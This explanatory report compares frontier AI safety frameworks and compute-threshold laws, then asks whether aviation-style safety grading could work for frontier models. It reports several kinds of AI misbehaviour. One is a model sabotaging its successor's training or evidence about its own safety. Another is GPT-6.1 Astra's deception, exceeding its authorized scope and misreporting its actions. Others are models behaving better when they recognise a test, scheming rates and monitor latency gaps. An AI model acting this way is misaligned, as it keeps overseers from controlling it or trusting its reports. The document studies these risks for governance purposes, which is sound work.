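The best-known schemes are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company wrote its own scheme and can change it. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that cover models mainly according to how much computation was used to train them.

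| Scheme | What is graded | Threshold | Duties triggered | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Abilities, and in one case how much people rely on the model | Four thresholds described in words | Safeguards, and a published analysis of the remaining risk | Required for the most capable models if the public report is heavily redacted, or if a company trust asks |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Abilities in three areas | High or Critical | Security controls and safeguards against misuse or misalignment | Mostly at OpenAI's discretion |
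| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Abilities in several areas of risk | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Mitigations and a safety case | "Where required or appropriate" |
| EU AI Act | Training computation, then abilities | More than 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | Independent evaluation under the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
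| California | Training computation and revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year for most duties | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | No audit, but developers disclose their use of outside assessors |
| New York | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | No audit |

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not attach test scores to its thresholds. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, to develop a new weapon that could do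 at least as much harm as COVID-19.

The threshold for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, depends partly on how people use the model. A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety.

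The remaining threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own work, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement, so doubling the speed would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

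The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised its definition in both April and July. Under the July version, AI does not cross the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the threshold would not be crossed, even though the tools were contributing a great deal, because the trend might simply continue.

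Interpreting the evidence also requires judgment. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

For known weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security controls against model theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

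Anthropic's plans for itself are weaker than its recommendations for the industry. For novel weapons, it recommends security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard, applied to more kinds of use.

Anthropic's experts set out the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already create the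 same risk, the board and the trust must approve it.

### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Anthropic used to commit to more than it does now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original arrangement, in which each capability level had a matching set of mitigations, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the mitigations in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

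Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment on February 24, 2026. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
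- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the case that motivated the change. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

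The argument is sound if a pause would put a worse developer in the lead, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back only if the other does. It is then stable for both to hold back, but also for neither to. The outcome depends largely on whether each can verify what the other is doing, and Anthropic's thresholds of "clear" or "strong" evidence could be difficult to meet when rivals keep their models secret.

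OpenAI's framework has had a related exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic has also moved away from fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid. Its 2023 policy specified details such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. By October 2024 Anthropic had found that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. It now uses ASLs only to describe current safeguards, and asks for a strong argument at each future threshold.

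### OpenAI's tiers and the rating of Astra

OpenAI tracks models' abilities in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model High or Critical in each area where the model reaches a threshold. For self-improvement, High means the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means the model is a superhuman AI researcher, or that it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic sets its speed threshold at a doubling, so the two companies could classify the same acceleration quite differently.

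According to the April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires security controls for a High rating in any area. High biological or cyber ability also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and High cyber ability probably requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The commentary notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical ratings.

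An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in 2026, to a model called Astra. A model is Critical on the cyber scale if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met this standard.

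That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and to start monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. A separate security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contributed to these decisions.

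OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a case. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour after being flagged, even if both time limits are met. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

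On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and warned that its safeguards might also block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. The highest tier thus changed who could use certain abilities and under what protections, but it didn't prevent the model's release.

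OpenAI concluded from these events that it needed to go beyond the Preparedness Framework. A model with dangerous cyber abilities can do harm while it is still in training, before anyone decides whether to release it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release.

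### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional mitigations. It runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. It also considers the model's abilities as a whole and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels.

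A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes these intermediate levels and a stricter security standard as improvements. The update also combines misalignment and AI research into one risk area. That makes sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has more chances to sabotage that research.

The required response is a safety case, an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, a designated internal body must approve the safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy the model broadly. Google DeepMind involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate." The commentary criticizes the governance section as thin and objects to the continued reliance on the company's own judgment.

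Google DeepMind also acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are still in development and that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. The second point resembles Anthropic's reason for changing its pause commitment.

### Why the laws count computation

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can estimate beforehand how much computation its training will take. For a typical language model:

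C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights, and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. With 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training would take about 104 days.

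Computation is a useful stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. It's also easier to check than a claim about biological weapons, since the developer has records of its chips and their running time. Using it also exempts most small companies, which can't afford training runs of this size.

But the relationship changes over time. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the rate in Anthropic's example, a developer could reproduce the abilities of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model after two years with a ninth of the computation, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, or improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer.

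A compute threshold can also include models that do little harm, such as a very large model that only translates text. It works better for deciding which models to examine than for measuring danger, and OpenAI treats it that way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets its legal duties, uses legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

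### What the laws require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

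The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, uses capability tiers for models that the computation threshold brings into scope. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what models can do, including one or more tiers that the model hasn't reached. They also need independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

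California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

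California doesn't specify which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are adequate. A company with undemanding thresholds could comply by publishing and following them. The main pressure on companies comes from having to make their thresholds public and from penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's approach, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. GovAI traces the California, New York and EU rules partly to developers' voluntary frameworks. This may be why the laws rely heavily on developers to define their own tiers.

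### Outside assessors

Anthropic requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The officer in charge of the policy, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each determine that the public version omits such information. The trust may also request a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

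Outside assessors have done more than this minimum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, piloted a shared approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside human control. In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report anticipated in the updated review.

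Assessors now also work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They work on site under rules covering conflicts of interest, interviews with employees and disputes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

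This gives outsiders much better evidence than a public report does, but the company still decides whether to release a model. METR is also involved in all of these arrangements, so a mistake in its methods could affect several assessments at once.

### METR's agreement that risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

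The reason matters for how long the conclusion will last. For a model to cause a catastrophe through deliberate sabotage, it has to be able to, it has to try, and nobody may stop it in time. The probability is therefore:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if it tries)

Invented values of 1%, 10% and 50% multiply to 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the first value to 50% and nothing else changes, the product is 2.5%, or 50 times higher. An assessment that depends on a model's limited ability can become outdated with the next model.

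METR was also unsure about the other two factors. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this, which is a strong practical argument for giving reviewers private access.

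Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument based mainly on the model's limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence about monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's willingness to deceive. METR describes that additional evidence as still weak.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

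Twenty-five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

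Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported the actions it had taken. For example, such a model might change ten files when a user asked it to fix one, and mention only that one.

OpenAI's tiers measure dangerous abilities, and neither problem is one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical cyber rating, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The Preparedness Framework lists related behaviors, such as hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards, as subjects for research and sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. So the tiers alone would not have explained why OpenAI released the first model but held back the second.

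The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of alignment tests, even without an order from an outside regulator. The reliability of such tests is harder to judge, since a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in use. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed checks at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and unpredictable behavior can emerge at each level of ability.

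## Could aviation and automotive grading work for frontier models?

Aviation and automotive grading could work for a frontier model in a particular job, such as changing a hospital's software, but it works poorly for the model itself. Until the model has a job, nobody can say what harm its failure would cause, so there is nothing to grade. The model can still be dangerous at that stage because somebody could steal or misuse it, so capability tiers would still be necessary.

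### What grading depends on

Grading works for aircraft and cars because seven conditions hold there, at least roughly. The table compares an ordinary component with a general-purpose model, before and after a company gives the model a fixed job.

| Condition | Aircraft or car component | General-purpose model with no set job | The same model in one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Yes | No | Yes |
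| Hazards that engineers can list | Mostly | A few, such as help with weapons | Mostly, for accidents |
| Severity known before design | Yes | Only a worst case | Yes |
| Bounded operating domain | Yes | No | Partly |
| Clear interface | Yes | Only until someone connects tools | Yes, if the tools are fixed |
| Objectives known to reduce error | Weak evidence | Very little evidence | Very little evidence |
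| Refusal where methods are missing | Yes in aviation | Mostly up to the developer | Possible |

Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate because they have no operational design domain, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In its September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggested asking applicants what task a system supports and what it shouldn't be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't answer either question completely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations don't systematically list the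 ways people could misuse their systems.

A full list of hazards would be very long. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 possible uses of AI agents in finance, 12 classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents, and five tiers of autonomy. That makes 3,120 combinations for one industry. Many would never occur, but each one that does could fail in several ways.

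Severity has the opposite problem, because the worst case is the same for every highly capable model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. A scale like aviation's, which depends on severity alone, would therefore give every such model the top grade. Carmakers also rate exposure and controllability, which could separate the models in principle, but developers have few past incidents from which to estimate those ratings.

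A chatbot's operating domain is hard to bound because users can change the subject at any moment, not because there are too many possible inputs. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, far fewer than the images that Daedalean's landing camera could produce. The landing system's domain is easier to bound because the system only has to handle daytime pictures of runways, and a pilot can ignore it everywhere else.

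The interface is clear when the model is only a file of weights, but less clear once a company connects it to other software. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe that links one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and lets teams create and modify agents continuously. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can change the model as well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Evaluating the original model provides little information about a copy altered in this way.

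The evidence that objectives reduce error is weak even in aviation, and weaker for frontier models. Khlaaf explains that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so rigorous design work gives less confidence in the result than it does for conventional software. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), researchers are producing safety mechanisms for agents faster than they are developing the theory needed to combine and certify them.

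Other industries refuse or discourage uses they can't assess. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the industrial standard IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above (4 is the strictest). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways don't currently use AI for tasks that need a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track. For frontier models, the developer usually makes this decision, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

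### EASA's position on general AI

According to mefby's summary, the draft third issue of EASA's concept paper covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which it treats as impossible to certify at present. EASA's own announcement of the draft does not mention the exclusion.

Despite this exclusion, the draft explicitly includes large language models, according to mefby, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. An airline supplier might therefore get approval for a language model that summarizes airport notices for pilots, but not for one that answers any question the crew asks. EASA would assess the model for its intended use and consider its other abilities only if they could affect that use.

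Defining a narrow job for a general-purpose model doesn't make the model safe enough to do it. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined frameworks that use language models in vehicle control and concluded that significant challenges still limit their use in real-time, safety-critical settings. A car has a clear function and well-established safety standards, so most of the seven conditions hold. The remaining difficulty is finding evidence that the model does the job reliably.

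### What frontier oversight could borrow

The best reason to borrow aviation's grading is that it matches the developer's work to the possible harm. Under a capability tier, a model that could help make a nerve agent has the same safeguards whether a customer uses it to plan a holiday or to run a chemical plant, but the plant needs much stronger evidence that the model won't make mistakes. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that engineers can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) while treating the control system as a black box, because the level depends on what happens if the system misbehaves. The same method would work for a system containing a frontier model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends more evidence and oversight as the risk of a deployment rises.

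However, customers can misstate how they will use a model. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent won't declare that purpose, and someone who steals the weights won't declare any use. Grading by consequence can therefore add requirements for a model used in a chemical plant, but it isn't a safe basis for removing misuse safeguards from a model whose declared use is planning holidays.

Aviation also separates how much harm a system could do from how much authority it has, and capability tests don't reveal either one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability (how well it performs on benchmarks) from its autonomy (how far it acts without its user). For example, a company can let the same model suggest a payment or send one. Aviation hasn't finished defining authority either. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that regulators must certify machines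 and also define the authority under which they fly.

The main difficulty with an authority scale is that a system's authority can grow after the system is approved. A supervisor who reads every proposed payment in January may be approving them without reading them by June. A regulator would have to check how people actually use the system. Aviation's AI levels are fixed during development, so they don't include this check.

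Independent checking is the easiest part to transfer. DO-178C requires much more of it at Level A than at Level D, while frontier developers mostly choose how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and uses ordinary software access plus limited private information. An audit at the next level takes months and includes staff interviews, unredacted safety cases, and the ability to remove the model's safeguards before examining it.

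These levels describe how closely auditors examine a system. A regulator would still have to decide which level each system needs, and could base that decision on the harm the system might cause. There may not be enough qualified auditors at first, since METR already takes part in most of the existing arrangements. That is a reason to reserve the deepest audits for the most dangerous uses, as DO-178C does.

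Finally, regulators could borrow the idea of a ceiling on how a model may be used. Frontier developers resist pausing because a less careful rival might overtake them, but a ceiling on use would restrict them much less. If a regulator barred language models from controlling a power grid without supervision, developers could still train the same models and sell them for everything else. Rivals selling to the same grid operators would face the same rule. However, a ceiling would not address stolen models or attackers, and the regulator would need to state in advance what evidence would justify raising it.

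### Objections and replies

#### Capability is not consequence

Aviation grading works back from a harm to the component, whereas frontier developers start with a model's capability and guess what harm it could cause. There is no accepted way to convert between capability and harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that most thresholds are qualitative or based on capability, and that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons is too vague to enforce consistently.

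*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. It then models how a capability could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high.

For example, suppose a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Twenty groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The limit allows the model to raise each group's chance by only one in 200,000. If the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance to three in 10,000, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, which is 40 times the limit. The developer's safeguards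 must therefore stop it from helping at least 97.5% of the groups.

All of these numbers are invented, and the number of groups is especially hard to know. Safeguards that stop 75% of groups are enough if there are two, but they have to stop 99.75% if there are 200. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

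They also warn that a company could produce an artificially low estimate to get under a threshold. One remedy is to have each assessor judge a single step, such as acquiring or releasing a weapon, so that nobody can see how their answer affects the result.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is more optimistic, and cites aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds. The precedent is weaker than the paper claims, because the limit applies to the aircraft's failure conditions and not to its software. Koessler and colleagues propose something close to aviation's approach, which sets a number for the harm but not for the part that nobody can measure.

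#### One model has countless uses

A frontier developer can't assess every customer's use of a model. Some people compare models to electricity, whose suppliers aren't responsible for everything customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already handles this problem, because causing a harm isn't enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to specify which harms a developer must consider. The case for including a harm is strongest where a single event could do very large damage and the developer supplies the user directly.

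For other harms, the company that deploys the model could do the grading. The number of deployments is a serious problem. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. But aviation grading places no requirements on software that has no effect on safety. A quick first classification could put most agents in a similar class, leaving assessors to examine the few that can move money, change medical records or control machinery.

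#### Attackers look for the weak point

People who want to misuse a chatbot search for requests that get past its safeguards, whereas fog occurs regardless of what a runway detector will misread. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 succeeds. An attacker who automatically tries 30,000 phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and share it. The average failure rate across ordinary users wouldn't reveal this risk.

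Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Misuse involves both, because an attacker first defeats the model's safeguards and the model's answer then helps the attacker harm someone else. Aviation's severity classes are useful for assessing that harm but not the attack on the safeguards.

Security engineers grade systems by the attacker they must withstand, as in the five-level RAND scale that Anthropic uses in its recommendations. A regulator could combine this with aviation and automotive grading by using the possible harm to decide how strong an attacker the safeguards must resist. Developers could then pay skilled people to attack the safeguards and record how many hours each successful attack took. They would have to repeat the test regularly because attackers would improve.

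#### Copies fail together

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day loses its system and can send patients elsewhere. If all the systems depend on the same model, an error in that model could disable all 1,000 on the same day. The second case is much worse, but an assessor who graded the hospitals one at a time would give them the same grade in both cases, because each hospital's average failure rate is the same.

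Aviation engineers don't count two copies of the same software as independent protection. Under the same rule, a company that used one copy of a model to check another couldn't claim credit for two independent protections. Hsu and colleagues go further by separately assessing any platform on which a company builds many agents. A breach of the platform's limits invalidates the assessment of every agent on it. A regulator could treat a widely used model the same way and rate the severity of a failure as if every copy failed at once.

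#### Models may behave differently when tested

Test results predict how a component will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. A frontier model, unlike a runway detector, may sometimes be able to tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests, it would misbehave only once or twice, so it would appear 20 times safer than it is. More tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around this estimate without correcting it.

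This uncertainty also affects encouraging results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which additional training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These rates come from tests, so the rate in real use could be higher if the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested.

The best reply is that some safeguards don't depend on the model's behavior. An agent whose account can only read a database can't delete it, whatever commands it issues, and engineers can test that restriction with ordinary methods. This makes a scale for authority more useful for frontier models than for runway detectors, because limiting authority is one of the few protections that still works if tests of the model are misleading. Limiting authority helps less where the model's answers can do harm directly, as a false claim that the next model is safe could.

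#### Standards take years

The joint committee has been working on the aviation standard for machine learning since 2019, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart. A standard for testing frontier models could therefore be obsolete before anyone finished it. Regulators sometimes respond by excluding the technology from their guidance, as Hsu and colleagues report US banking agencies did in April 2026 when they put generative and agentic AI outside the scope of their model risk guidance.

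The scale can last much longer than the methods. Aviation's five letter grades date from 1992, and engineers have since changed much of how they build and test software. A law could fix the severity classes, the rules on independence and the authority to refuse a use, while a technical body updated the tests every few months. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about risk thresholds, which can stay the same while companies find better ways to meet them. However, a quickly rewritten test may not work, so the ceiling would have to stay in place for uses where the new tests were still unproven.

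### Grading an agent's authority

Several proposals already grade AI agents by autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Directs every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works with the agent |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
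| L4 | Approver | Approves actions only in specified risky situations |
| L5 | Observer | Can only watch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable model can work at any level of autonomy. They propose that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Other agents could read the certificate before dealing with that agent. The certificate resembles EASA's AI level, which also depends on the most a system can ever do.

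A certificate would usefully limit an agent's authority, but it doesn't grade the harm the agent could do. An agent that chooses music without supervision and one that controls a water pump could both be L5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes agents more fully, by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They argue that without such distinctions, regulators would apply the same rules to very different agents, either obstructing harmless ones or missing dangerous ones. Their profile would help a regulator distinguish the music agent from the pump agent, but it doesn't specify what evidence either needs.

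Companies have begun to add a scale for consequence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels by Feng and colleagues to sort the agents a company builds for itself into risk tiers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's possible impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. The head of the business line sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. The countersignature adds a modest degree of independence, since the head of the business line benefits from a low score.

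That scheme also counts human oversight twice. Its example of the highest impact is an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, but the autonomy score already measures human confirmation. If a bank adds a confirmation step, both scores could fall even if the step catches very few errors. The landing aid had the same problem when its developer relied on the pilot to lower both the severity and the AI level.

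Hsu and colleagues avoid much of this by asking for proof that the human is checking. In T2, the middle of their five autonomy tiers, the agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every important action. An agent qualifies for T2 only if the approval records show reviewers taking time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent moves to T3, where it handles the task and a person steps in only on request. The bank may also insert harmless but incorrect proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

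The working draft also provides three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without testing anything. At Level 2, it tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. An agent that fails a critical safety condition doesn't pass, however good its average performance. This draft comes closest to aviation's method, but unlike in aviation, the possible harm doesn't automatically determine the level of evidence. The bank chooses the level unless a regulator or standards body sets it, so it could give an agent that moves money the same Level 1 assessment as one that reads policy documents.

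### One model in three jobs

The two ways of grading can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement. One company offers it to the public as a chatbot that can only answer questions. Another uses it as a coding agent that changes the software hospitals use to order drugs. Its developer uses it as an automated researcher that writes training code for the next model and runs that model's safety tests.

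Khlaaf recommends building AI risk frameworks on methods such as MIL-STD-882E, the military standard that combines severity with control. The table uses that standard's index, where 1 is the strictest. Applying it took some interpretation because the standard was written with weapons and machinery in mind.

| | Public chatbot | Coding agent | Automated researcher |
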